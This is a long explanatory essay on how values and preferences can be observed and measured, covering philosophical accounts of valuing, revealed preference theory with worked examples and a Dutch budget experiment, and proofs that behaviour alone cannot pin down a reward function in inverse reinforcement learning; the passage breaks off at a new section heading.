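# Observing and measuring what people value

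## What it would take to observe a value

Researchers in several disciplines try to find out what people value. Economists watch what people choose, psychologists give them questionnaires, anthropologists live among them, and machine-learning researchers train computer systems on their clicks and ratings. All these methods produce claims that a person or group values something, such as honour, privacy, or equality between the sexes. It is less clear what such a claim is about and what would show it to be true.

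A man says he values his health, and he seems sincere. He smokes every day but wishes he didn't want to. Someone who only watched him buy cigarettes might conclude that he cares little about his health, while someone who only interviewed him might conclude that he cares a lot. What would either of them have to observe to know what he values?

### Wanting and valuing

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. At eleven in the morning, with a packet in his hand, the smoker prefers smoking to not smoking. Economists call a preference "revealed" when they infer it from what a person chose while other options were open to him. A desire is a state that inclines a person towards something. He can have several desires that pull in different directions, and his preference between two options is the ranking that results from them.

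Formal theories represent these rankings with numbers. Decision theory, as *Desire Beyond Belief* describes it, represents a rational agent's beliefs with a probability function and the agent's desires with a value function. The value function, which economists call a utility function and machine-learning researchers call a reward function, gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. If smoking gets 2 and abstaining gets 1, the function represents a man who prefers to smoke. If only the ranking matters, 200 and 5 would represent the same preference. The smoker's case is difficult because the numbers don't record whether a craving or a settled aim produced his ranking.

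A person's values, in the sense needed here, are the things they treat as worth pursuing, protecting or honouring, over and above wanting them at a given moment. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) illustrates the difference with a frustrated parent who wants to treat her child fairly but sometimes also wants to scream. We could correctly say that she values treating the child fairly, but not that she values screaming.

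One value can also outweigh another. Kauppinen (2006), in *Lovers of the Good*, points out that he can value an evening alone at home but value time with his partner more, in which case he will not think that he ought to stay in. Similarly, the smoker may value his health but value the quiet ten minutes a cigarette gives him even more, though his wish to be rid of the craving makes that reading less natural.

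### Accounts of valuing

Philosophers have given different accounts of what valuing adds to wanting, and these accounts imply different things for an observer to look for. David Lewis held that "valuing is just desiring to desire". *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023) traces this formula to Harry Frankfurt's picture of levels of desire. Frankfurt's own example, which is close to the smoker, is an unwilling addict who can meaningfully claim that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own (1971, quoted on a Pomona College course page). Frankfurt contrasts him with the "wanton", who may also have conflicting desires but has no preference about which of them prevails.

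The smoker wants not to want cigarettes, so on Lewis's account it would be odd to list smoking among his values. But this wish does not show that he values health. He might want to lose the craving because cigarettes are expensive, or because his daughter complains about the smell. The observer would have to find out whether he wants to want good health, and a wish about cigarettes is only indirect evidence of that.

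For Michael Smith, to value a thing is to believe it valuable, which means believing that there is normative reason to act in certain ways towards it. (A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not it motivates anyone.) Gary Watson had earlier tied valuing to judging good. Such an account has to explain how someone can believe that health is good and still light another cigarette. Smith takes up a related problem in his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). He borrows from Michael Stocker a list of conditions, including tiredness, illness and despair, in which a person sees the good to be had but lacks the desire to seek it. Smith concludes that someone who judges an action desirable either has some motive to do it or is irrational. Because the motive need not be the strongest one, a daily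 smoker can still believe that health is good. An observer who takes Smith's view would look for signs of a motive that is repeatedly outweighed, such as abandoned attempts to stop.

Other philosophers think that no single desire or belief is enough. Samuel Scheffler complains that accounts like those of Lewis and Smith omit emotional vulnerability. By Jahn and Beck's report, he takes valuing a thing to involve at least these elements:

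- a belief that the thing is good, valuable or worthy;
- a susceptibility to various emotions about it, depending on the circumstances;
- a disposition to experience those emotions as merited;
- a disposition to treat certain facts about it as reasons when deciding what to do.

A smoker meets a good part of this description if he dreads the result of his chest X-ray, thinks the dread appropriate, and counts "bad for the lungs" against a cigarette even when he goes on to smoke it. Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder, whose work Kauppinen discusses, propose a looser list: a conscious belief that the thing is good, motivation to promote it, guilt at failing to, and a desire to desire it. Each item counts to some degree, but none is necessary or sufficient alone. Rossi and colleagues object to accounts of valuing based on desire, belief, care or combinations of these, and argue that valuing a thing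 is having a sentiment towards it. On their view, there are as many ways of valuing as there are types of sentiment.

Eric Schwitzgebel ties valuing more closely to conduct. In *Desiring, valuing, and believing good* (2012), he treats valuing one thing over another as a way of living, with a characteristic pattern of behaviour, experience and thought. On his view, aliens who showed this pattern in favour of gold over molybdenum would value gold more, even if nobody knew how they worked inside.

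Jahn and Beck distinguish two accounts of valuing. On the *surface-account*, to value something is to have the characteristic dispositions to a sufficient degree. These dispositions are tendencies to act, feel and deliberate in certain ways when the occasion arises. On the *layer-account*, to value something is to have a mental state that represents it as valuable. The difference matters a good deal for observing values, because the dispositions are the valuing itself on the surface-account but typically effects of valuing, and so evidence of it, on the layer-account.

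Their test case is Barak, once an attentive partner to Abby, who falls into a severe depression. He no longer works at resolving tensions between them, hardly reacts to her good or bad fortune, and gives her needs no special weight. When asked, he sincerely says he still values the partnership. Under the layer-account, his answer can be sufficient evidence that he does. Under the surface-account, he does not, unless we redescribe the dispositions that count, for example as a tendency to put Abby's needs first *when not depressed*. We could redescribe the smoker's disposition in the same way. He fails every day to show a disposition to refuse cigarettes, but he may have a disposition to refuse them when he has no craving, which an observer has few chances to see.

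Jahn and Beck do not choose between the accounts. They suspect that the choice depends on whether people want the concept of valuing to explain conduct by something in the mind, or to capture how a person will act when it matters and discourage easy excuses. They add that, awkwardly, deciding between these purposes depends in turn on the values of the person deciding.

### Whether he values it and whether it is valuable

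"He values his health," said of a smoker, is an attribution of value, a claim that a certain person values a certain thing. "Health is good" is a value judgement. The two are easy to confuse because both terms contain the word "value". Steinert (2023), in *Philosophy and Value*, illustrates the difference with a picture. Saying that it has a wooden frame describes it, while calling the frame good-looking evaluates it. An attribution of value is a description, so someone can accept or deny that the smoker values his health whether they think health is overrated or the greatest of goods.

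People can value worthless things and neglect valuable ones. They can also call a thing good without wanting it. Steinert cites Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of a medicine that someone praises but has no desire to take. The way a person values something may also differ from the way it is valuable. For example, a smoker might care about his health only because he needs it to keep his job, although health is worth having for its own sake.

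What value is determines how far findings about valuing bear on value judgements. In Steinert's account of the debate, objectivists hold that a thing has its value whatever attitude anyone takes to it, so for them evidence about people's attitudes would not by itself settle what is good. Subjectivists hold that the attitudes confer the value. But even a theory that defines value in terms of psychology can distinguish what someone values from what is a value. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999) proposes that values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. The smoker is only one man, and his conditions are not ideal, so what he values now may or may not be a value in Lewis's sense.

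Researchers disagree about whether everyday speech respects this separation. Knobe and Roedder suggest that people deciding whether someone values a thing consider, among other things, whether it really is good. Kauppinen replies that the ordinary concept covers only psychological facts, and that a general habit of interpreting people charitably can explain why the speaker's own morals affect the judgment. If he is right about the concept, two observers who disagree about the worth of health are still answering the same question about the smoker.

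### Measurement and the example of temperature

An observer can see a smoker strike a match but can't see how much he values his health. That alone doesn't rule out measuring it, since nobody sees temperature either. People infer how warm a room is from the height of the liquid in a thermometer. Measuring a property means following a procedure that assigns it a number or grade, so that differences in the result correspond to differences in the property.

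We can infer the temperature from the column only if the thermometer has had time to reach the temperature of the air and equal lengths of the column stand for equal steps in temperature. The reading itself cannot confirm either condition, and the second is hard to check. If a maker marks a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer at the same cold point and the same warm point, and divides the space between evenly, the two will disagree slightly in the middle because the liquids do not expand in the same proportion. To find out directly which liquid expands evenly, the maker would already need to know the temperature. Physicists solved this problem by comparing many instruments and, later, by developing a theory of heat that defines temperature without reference to any particular liquid.

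*Construct validity* is psychologists' term for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test can give consistent results without it. For example, a questionnaire on how much people value health could give steady scores for years while mostly measuring how much they like to appear sensible. To check, a researcher looks at whether the scores correlate with other signs of valuing health, whether they are distinct from signs of something else, and whether they predict what valuing health should predict. For the smoker, the other signs might include his medical appointments, his reaction to bad news about his lungs, and what he would pay for a cure for the craving.

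Suppose these signs disagree. When instruments for measuring temperature disagree, an accepted theory helps researchers decide which one is wrong. There are still competing theories of valuing, as the case of Barak shows. A researcher who follows the surface-account will treat the daily cigarettes as part of the valuing itself, while one who follows the layer-account will treat them as evidence of it that may be misleading. The two researchers could agree on every observation and still disagree about whether a test is valid.

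### Three ways in which a finding may depend on the observer

People sometimes say that values are in the eye of the observer, or that no one can measure them neutrally. Such a remark may mean at least three different things.

**The procedure may change what it measures.** A cold thermometer slightly cools a small cup of tea, and a physicist can correct for that. When an interviewer asks a smoker how much he values his health, he may never have considered the question before, and he may settle on an answer because she asked. Her question may have altered a value he already had, produced one where there was none, or changed only his words. These possibilities call for different evidence, and we can't tell them apart from a changed answer alone.

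**The observer may have to add an assumption about how the person decides.** Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, describe two camps. One sees addiction as a brain disease that removes addicts' control over what they do, while the other sees drug-taking as ordinary intentional action, which springs from beliefs and desires and remains subject to self-control. From the same behaviour, an observer in the first camp will learn very little about the smoker's values, while one in the second will learn at least that, on each occasion, he wanted the cigarette more than he wanted to abstain. Stephen Kershnar summarizes Savulescu and Foddy's *A Liberal Account of Addiction* as holding that nobody knows whether an addict values anything more than satisfying his addictive desire. If so, the smoker's regrets do not settle the matter either, since the observer must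 further assume that they reflect his values and that the craving interferes with them.

**The observer may have to understand the value, or share it, to recognise it.** Health is easy to recognise because almost every observer cares about it. But the man might smoke a pipe each evening because his father did, and feel that giving it up would be disloyal. An observer who doesn't understand that kind of loyalty might record a nicotine habit and miss what he values. Philosophers have made the same point about thick concepts, such as *cruel* and *brave*, which describe and evaluate at once. Understanding a value is a weaker requirement than sharing it, though, since a historian can learn to recognise a duellist's concern for honour without any inclination to fight.

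None of these three claims entails the others. A biographer who reads the smoker's diary after his death cannot change what he valued, but she still has to decide whether to treat his smoking as compulsive. His doctor may fully share his concern for health and recognise it at once, and may still change it by asking about it. An observer with a correct theory of how the man decides might still lack the idea of loyalty needed to make sense of the pipe. The claims are also distinct from subjectivism about value, which concerns the attitudes that give things their worth and not the observer who studies those attitudes. Each claim has to be tested separately for each method, and the evidence may, for instance, support one claim for questionnaires and a different one for choices.

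## What people's choices show about their preferences

Economists often know exactly what people bought and at what prices, but very little about why. Revealed preference theory lets them infer preferences from these purchases without knowing the reasons. Researchers don't have to interview the shopper, and reading last month's receipt can't affect what she bought. But a receipt lists only her purchases, so researchers have to find out or assume what else she could have bought and what she thought she was getting.

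### The consistency condition

Paul Samuelson began revealed preference theory in 1938. Economists at the time explained demand by preferences or utility, and many thought nobody could measure utility. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), Samuelson wanted to remove such unobservable things from economics and derive the same conclusions about demand from restrictions on choice alone. His restriction was that if a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she must not buy B on another day when she could have afforded A.

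Checking choices one pair at a time can miss an inconsistency. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea. She never contradicts herself about any pair, but her choices form a circle, so no set of numbers can rank the three drinks to match them. If she would pay a penny for each swap to a drink she prefers, a trader could sell her three swaps that leave her with the drink she started with. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added a restriction that rules out circles of any length, and used it to derive everything that utility theory had implied about demand.

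Economists now often test whether a shopper's choices satisfy the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*. Basket A is directly revealed preferred to basket B if the shopper bought A when B cost no more. A is revealed preferred to B if a chain of such purchases leads from A to B. The axiom requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, the shopper never bought B when A was cheaper.

A shopper who maximizes a utility function and always prefers having more will satisfy this axiom. Each link in a chain leads to a basket with the same or lower utility. A link to a strictly cheaper basket leads to lower utility, since the shopper could have bought that basket and spent the leftover money on something else. If a chain returned to its starting point through such a link, the starting basket would have lower utility than itself. In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that if a finite list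 of purchases satisfies the axiom, the shopper could have been maximizing some utility function throughout. He also showed how to construct one.

### A shopper with a score of 0.67

A fish stall sells cod and hake by the fillet, and the prices change overnight.

| Day | Price of cod | Price of hake | What she buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | €1 | €2 | 1 cod, 4 hake | €9 | €6 |
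| Tuesday | €2 | €1 | 4 cod, 1 hake | €9 | €6 |

On Monday she paid €9 when the Tuesday basket would have cost €6. If she was maximizing a utility function, the Monday basket must have had the higher utility, because otherwise she could have done better by buying the Tuesday basket and spending the spare €3 on more fish. On Tuesday the same reasoning gives the Tuesday basket the higher utility, but no function can rank each basket above the other.

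If her purchases are swapped, so that she buys four cod and one hake on Monday and one cod and four hake on Tuesday, for €6 each time, the contradiction disappears, because on each day the other basket would have cost €9, more than she spent. One utility function that fits these choices scores each basket by its cost on the day it is cheaper. Any basket she could buy for €6 on Monday scores at most 6, and the one she chose scores exactly 6, since it costs €6 on Monday and €9 on Tuesday. She therefore could not have done better on Monday, and the same holds for Tuesday.

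Afriat's construction extends this idea to any number of purchases. For each purchase, it multiplies a basket's cost at that day's prices by a positive number and adds another number. The basket's score is the lowest of the results. The multipliers and added numbers must be chosen so that every basket she bought gets its score from the day she bought it. Such numbers exist exactly when her purchases satisfy the axiom. More than one set of numbers works, and quite different rankings of the baskets she never bought may also fit her purchases. Similarly, in inverse reinforcement learning, where machine-learning researchers infer a reward function from behaviour, more than one function can fit.

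Few people satisfy the axiom exactly over a long run of choices, so in 1972 Afriat proposed an efficiency index that measures how far they fall short. It uses a number *e* between 0 and 1, and a chosen basket counts as revealed preferred only to baskets that cost at most *e* times what the shopper spent. When *e* is 1, this is the original test. When *e* is 0.9, the fish buyer still contradicts herself, because 0.9 × €9 is €8.10 and the rejected basket cost only €6. The contradiction disappears when *e* falls to 6/9, or about 0.67, where her purchases are compatible with her liking the two baskets equally.

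The index is the largest *e* at which the violations disappear. A score of 0.67 means that we have to shrink her budgets by a third when we compare baskets before any utility function fits her choices. If the rejected basket had cost €8.91 each day, her score would have been 0.99, and most people would call the slip trivial. The score doesn't show which day she slipped, if she slipped at all.

### A budget experiment with Dutch households

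Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used the index to compare people who differ in income, education and age. They recruited 1,182 adults from an online panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands, and gave each of them 25 choices. In each choice, according to their 2013 working paper, the participant clicked on a straight line on the screen, and the position of the click set how many points went into each of two accounts. The computer would pay out one account, with equal chances for either, so the split determined how much risk the participant took.

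The slope of each budget line set the rate at which people could trade points in one account for points in the other. On a line that ran from 100 points in the first account to 50 in the second, giving up one point in the second added two to the first. The computer drew the lines at random so that many of them crossed, because choices from lines that never cross can't contradict each other. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid €0.25 for each point earned in it.

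The average index was 0.881, so removing a typical person's violations meant cutting their budgets by about 12 per cent. Students and staff at Berkeley had averaged 0.954 in an earlier laboratory version, which was more demanding because it used 50 budgets. Within the Dutch sample, the cut needed was 3.3 percentage points larger for people with low incomes than for those with high incomes. It was also 2.6 points larger for people with low education than for those with high education, 2.4 points larger for women than for men, and 5.1 points larger for old people than for young people.

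In the result that drew most interest, Choi and colleagues found that households had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth when the person managing their finances scored one standard deviation higher, after allowing for income, education, occupation and family structure. They conclude that the index captures a decision-making ability that carries over from the experiment to everyday life. The estimate is imprecise, since the main comparison rests on 517 households and self-reported wealth, but it barely changed when the researchers also accounted for income from earlier years. The direction of influence is less certain, because people with savings to manage get practice at dividing money between risky accounts, which could raise their scores.

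The experiment also shows that consistency is a weak requirement. Twenty-nine participants put everything into the same account in almost every round. Someone who always does this gets a perfect score, because she might be maximizing the amount in that account. But whenever the other account is cheaper, choosing it would give her the same chance of a larger payment. To detect this, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with a copy in which the accounts were swapped, and the average score fell to 0.733. The correction is sensible, but it tests more than consistency, because it assumes that nobody has a good reason to care which account pays out.

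A low score is also ambiguous. Choi and colleagues say it could come from errors in calculation, slips of the hand, rules of thumb that people use to save effort, or preferences that depend on something the researcher did not record, such as a reference point that changes between rounds. In the last case, a participant might choose well by her own standards in every round and still score badly.

### The last apple

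Amartya Sen wrote about the relation between conduct and preference in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argued that we cannot tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

In his best-known example, a dinner guest sees one apple left in the basket and takes nothing, out of politeness. If there had been two, she would have taken one. She therefore chooses *nothing* over *this apple* when those are the only options, but *this apple* over *nothing* when *that apple* is also available. Her choices violate the consistency conditions, although they are easy to understand.

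*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses another of Sen's cases. A distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she accepts. If the acquaintance instead offers a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays at home. Her choice changes because she learns something about the house from the offer of cocaine, and tea there no longer looks like the same option, not because of a rule of manners.

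The same pattern appears in animals. *Preference reversal or limited sampling?* (Natenzon, 2016) discusses data on mate choice in túngara frogs, which Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan had taken as evidence of irrationality. In data of this kind, B wins most trials when A and B are the only options, but A wins most trials when C is also present. Random error around fixed utilities cannot produce this, because A must beat B on any trial where it beats both B and C, so adding C should never raise A's share. Natenzon suggests that the frogs may be rational but choosing on limited information, so the same pattern can result from limited information as well as from a guest's courtesy or a visitor's suspicion.

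### What the shopper believed

Daniel Hausman raises the related objection that we can't infer what someone prefers from what she chose unless we know what she thought she was choosing. Beck illustrates this with Johanna Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she mistakes it for avocado cream. An economist who inferred that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful would make bad predictions about what she will eat next.

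The fish buyer may have been in a similar position. On both days she bought more of whichever fish was more expensive. If she believes a high price means fresh fish, then on Monday she bought four fresh hake and on Tuesday she passed over hake she thought was stale. In that case, her score of 0.67 reflects the economist's decision to treat Monday's hake and Tuesday's hake as the same good.

Belief is even harder to leave out when several people's choices interact. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each would like the other to reverse. Neither can choose that outcome, so neither can directly reveal a preference for it, and what each does depends on what she expects the other to do. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) considers game theory an especially clear case of this problem and recommends that economists abandon the notion of revealed preference.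 He thinks its defenders reasonably demanded testable theories but mistakenly concluded that such theories must not mention subjective states.

### Describing the options more finely

A natural reply to Sen and Hausman is that the economist was wrong to describe the guest's options as an apple or nothing. She chose between *taking the last apple* and *leaving it*, and on another evening between *taking one of two apples* and *taking none*. Her choices don't conflict when the options are described this way. Bossert and Suzumura treat the visitor's case similarly. The visitor prefers tea in a house free of cocaine to staying at home, and staying at home to tea in a house where people take it. When she is invited to tea, she doesn't know which kind of house it is, but she thinks the risk is worth taking. Once she is also offered cocaine, she knows that people there take it and prefers to stay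 at home.

Bossert and Suzumura propose a different repair for the apple case. They keep the plain descriptions of the options and add a list of forbidden pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that a norm prohibits on that menu. The chosen option then has to be at least as good as everything on the menu that the norm allows. If the list forbids taking the apple when it is the only one, the guest's behaviour fits a simple preference for apples over nothing. But the method doesn't limit which norms may go on the list, so an economist who wrote it after seeing the choices could forbid everything the person did not take, and any behaviour would then count as rational. Bossert and Suzumura do not recommend arbitrary lists, but the right list can't be worked out from the choices alone.

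Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) is the most developed defence of revealed preference along these lines. Thoma grants Hausman that economists have to consult beliefs to say which options a person faces. She calls this a "limited mentalism" and holds that it leaves the core of the theory intact, since a preference can still be a pattern in choices among options described this way. Beck quotes her two rules for describing them. The description should agree with what the person believes about her possible actions and their consequences, provided those beliefs are consistent. It should also include any feature she perceives that affects her choice, meaning that she would choose differently in some situation if she believed the feature were absent. Under these rules, Sam's option was a spoonful of avocado cream, and the description of the guest's apple should include that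 it was the last in the basket.

On this view, economists can leave the causes of choice unexamined. They need not wait for psychologists to agree on how people decide, and the theory applies to people who decide in very different ways. These are advantages for someone who wants to forecast how a tax on hake will change sales of cod. Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the opposing view that preferences are real phenomena we do not observe directly, like electrons in physics. Beck adds that their approach can also leave aside the details of psychology, because it identifies a preference by its role in producing choices, not by how the brain carries out that role.

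Another of Thoma's examples, which Beck turns against her, shows why this disagreement matters. A woman drinks coffee for the taste on ordinary days, but tea before an important meeting, to keep calm. Suppose we watch her only on ordinary days. "She prefers coffee to tea" then perfectly summarizes what we saw. But it is wrong as a claim about whatever in her produces the choices, and it would lead us to predict that she will drink coffee before her next important meeting, when she will in fact drink tea.

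### Who decides how fine the description must be

We can remove any inconsistency by describing the options in enough detail. If *hake on Monday* and *hake on Tuesday* are different goods, the fish buyer never had the chance to buy Monday's basket on Tuesday, and her score rises from 0.67 to 1. But everyone else's score would also be 1, because no option would ever appear twice. We could then learn nothing about next week's purchases from last week's, so someone has to limit how finely the options are described.

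Thoma's rule allows a feature into the description of an option only if it makes a difference to the person's choice. Beck objects that a feature makes a difference because the person's preferences are sensitive to it. He thinks the rule therefore requires the same information as an earlier proposal by philosophers, which was to describe options by whatever the person's preferences track. This objection may not hold, because an economist can find out that the number of apples matters to a guest by varying it and watching what she chooses, without asking about her motives.

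Mistakes are a more serious problem for the rule. Suppose a diner always orders the first wine on the list, and would notice if the list were rearranged. Being listed first affects her choice, so it goes into the description, and by the rule she consistently prefers wines that come first. Most of us would say that she doesn't care about the order and just wants to avoid reading the list. Both explanations predict the same choices, so successful forecasts don't favour either. To choose between them, we need what theorists call a normative assumption, here that position on a list is not worth caring about. Choi and colleagues made such an assumption about the two accounts when they added the mirror images. We need the same kind of judgement for preference reversals, in which people's rankings change with how a researcher asks for them.

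A smoker who values his health throws away a packet of cigarettes in the morning and buys another at noon. If we describe his options as *smoking* and *not smoking*, his choices contradict each other. If we include *smoking during a craving* as a separate option, his choices are consistent, and we can report that he prefers to smoke only when he craves a cigarette. We can't tell from either description whether the noon purchase was a lapse. That hardly matters for forecasting tobacco sales, but it is most of what we need to know to work out what he values, and whoever describes his choices has to decide it themselves.

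### Choices designed to separate motives

Researchers can learn more about the motives behind people's choices by designing the choices themselves. People may share money out of generosity, guilt or a dislike of inequality, and the usual experiment, in which one person divides a fixed sum with a passive stranger, can't separate these motives. While the giver has more, each coin she gives both helps the stranger and reduces the inequality between them. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, therefore varied the two players' payoffs independently. Each option gave the chooser and the other player between one and five units each, which makes 625 possible pairs of options. Some pairs distinguish generosity from a dislike of inequality. For example, if one option gives both players three units and the other gives the chooser three and the other player five, someone who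 cares only about the other player's gain will choose the unequal split, while someone who only dislikes inequality will choose the equal one.

Stanley and colleagues compared 526 candidate utility functions on such choices and found that most people give a stranger's payoff some positive weight, but weigh their own about nine times as heavily. They also point out that a fitted function can capture only the distinctions it has terms for. If it has no term for altruism, concern for the stranger will appear as a dislike of inequality. In their own functions, they describe each option by its payoffs and deliberately leave out reputation, intentions and social norms. So if a participant had given money away only because keeping it seemed rude, as Sen's guest left the apple, her manners would have appeared in the fitted function as a concern about payoffs.

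## Proofs about what behaviour leaves open

Before fitting any utility function, Stanley and colleagues had to decide how a preference turns into a choice. They assumed that people usually pick the option with the higher utility but sometimes make random mistakes. Machine-learning researchers have shown that without any assumptions of this kind, even a complete record of what a woman would do in every possible situation is compatible with her loving what she gets, hating it, or not caring at all.

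### From behaviour back to reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function and a computer searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. *Inverse* reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that could have produced it. The method resembles revealed preference theory, but it covers sequences of acts in which each act changes what the person can do next, as when a driver changes lanes to reach an exit. Researchers describe such behaviour as a *policy*, a rule that gives an act for every situation the person could be in.

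Some engineers use the method only to copy an expert, such as a human driver. If the car drives well, they need not care whether the inferred reward matches what the driver wanted. But that match matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what people value.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell found in 2000 that too many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, if the reward is zero for every act in every situation, all behaviour earns the same total, so whatever a person does is the best she could have done. Early methods dealt with this by choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

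Other ambiguities are less troubling. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, adopt an existing division of these into two kinds. The first concerns only the scale of the rewards, which does not affect which behaviour is best. More observation resolves the second. For example, a man who walks past the bakery every morning may want to smell the bread or take the shortest route, and we can find out which by watching him on a day when the road is closed.

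Both points assume that the person acts in the best way to get what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what we can infer if she may be irrational in ways we don't know.

### Three women who eat cake

They split the explanation of behaviour into a reward function, *R*, and a *planner*, *p*, the process that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. Applying it to the reward function gives the policy, π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. An observer sees only π and has to recover both *p* and *R*, which is like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and asked which numbers they are.

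Suppose a woman finds a cake in her kitchen every evening. She eats a slice if the cake is fresh and leaves it if it is stale. Three explanations fit her behaviour.

| | Reward for fresh cake | Reward for no cake | Reward for stale cake | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake-lover | 1 | 0 | −1 | Takes the option with the highest reward |
| Cake-hater | −1 | 0 | 1 | Takes the option with the lowest reward |
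| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | 0 | Eats fresh cake and leaves stale cake, whatever the rewards |

The cake-lover values fresh cake at 1, stale cake at −1 and no cake at 0, and picks the option with the highest value, so they eat fresh cake and leave stale cake. The cake-hater always picks the option she likes least, so she eats fresh cake, which she dislikes, and leaves stale cake, which she would have enjoyed. The creature of habit has no preferences but does the same things anyway. All three behave identically, so we can't tell them apart by watching what they eat.

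But they need different help. Suppose a helper must decide whether to keep fresh cake in the house. Keeping it there gives the cake-lover 1, the cake-hater −1 and the creature of habit 0, while not keeping it gives each of them 0. He should therefore buy cake for the cake-lover and keep it away from the cake-hater, but his choice makes no difference to the creature of habit.

We can measure his possible mistakes by their *regret*, the difference between the reward she gets and the most he could have got for her. Buying cake has a regret of 1 if she hates it, and not buying it has a regret of 1 if she loves it. If he tosses a coin, his expected regret is one half in either case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that if a helper knows nothing about the reward function, then whatever he does, there is some reward function for which his regret is at least half of the worst possible.

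### Why more observation does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies even when the observer knows the woman's policy perfectly, including what she would do in situations he has not seen. Putting her in a hotel where cake costs ten euros would be a good test of ordinary habit, since a creature of habit might order it without looking at the price, while a cake-lover might hesitate. But a "habit" in their sense is the entire list of what she does in every situation, so it already includes what she would do in the hotel.

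Their first theorem follows almost immediately. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. So behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

We can construct the cake-hater without a list. For any planner *p*, we can define an opposite planner, −*p*, which does with a reward function what *p* would do with its negative. If we also reverse the rewards, the two reversals cancel and the behaviour is the same as before. This is true in both the kitchen and the hotel, so we can never tell the cake-lover from the cake-hater by moving her to a new place.

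### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations, a rule known as Occam's razor, isn't enough to rule out the cake-hater and the all-purpose habit, which most people would dismiss as contrived. Scientists often use this rule to deal with contrived explanations, and in many learning problems it is enough to get started.

Here, the complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for the woman's policy is 1,000 bits long, and the instruction "apply this planner to this reward function" takes 20 bits. Adding that instruction to any planner and reward function that explain her behaviour gives a program for her policy. Every such pair must therefore take at least 980 bits, since a shorter pair would give a program for her policy of under 1,000 bits.

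The description of the creature of habit comes very close to this limit. It consists of the policy and a statement that she wants nothing, which adds perhaps 20 bits. The total is 1,020 bits, so no other explanation can be more than 40 bits shorter. A bare version of the cake-lover is about as short. We give a reward of 1 to whatever the woman does and 0 to everything else, and have her choose the highest reward. Reversing both the rewards and the choice rule gives a cake-hater, whose description is a few bits longer.

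A friend might say that she likes cake but cares more about her teeth, and that she gives in when she has had a long day. To derive her exact behaviour from this description, we would have to state how much more she cares about her teeth, how tired she must be to give in, and how the two combine. Armstrong and Mindermann make the point with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, though the digits have nothing to do with the goods' value. A full account of this bias would have to give its size for each person and each kind of good, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

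So the friend's account is probably much longer than the contrived ones. It also has an opposite, in which the woman wants bad teeth and all her tendencies are reversed. Describing that opposite takes only a few extra bits, so we can't use simplicity to choose between those two either.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider other ways of measuring complexity. Including the time a program takes to run does not remove the problem. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not remove it either, since a reward of zero is as simple as a reward function can be, and "choose the action with the highest reward" is a very simple planner. A requirement that the two be about equally complex could be met by using one contrived pair in half of the situations and another in the rest.

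### What is proved and what is argued

Armstrong and Mindermann prove outright that any reward function fits any behaviour, but their claims about simplicity depend on the programming language used to measure it. Someone could design a language in which the true account of the woman is the single symbol "0" and every other account is enormously long. They exclude this by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which steps such as reversing a reward function take only short programs. Most people would accept this requirement, though there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

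They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account is more complex than the contrived ones. Their arguments for this are qualitative: biases are intricate, people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and many have tried and failed to find a simple recipe for getting from behaviour to a sensible account of it. But the razor fails even if the conjecture is false. The contrived accounts are always close to the shortest possible, so the sensible one could at best be about as short.

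The woman may still have preferences, and we may still be right to dismiss the cake-hater, but our reasons for doing so do not come from her behaviour or from a general liking for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premises *normative assumptions* and compare the result to David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The comparison is a little loose, because "she likes cake" is a claim about her, not about the worth of cake. The assumptions are normative because they settle which of her acts count as mistakes.

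How much the proof leaves open also depends on what valuing is. On the layer-account, the three women behave the same way but have different mental states, and there is a fact about which of them we are watching. Someone who holds the surface-account could reply that valuing also includes feelings and thoughts, which a record of acts leaves out. On that account, if the women were alike in these too, they would value the same things.

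### Assuming that people are nearly rational

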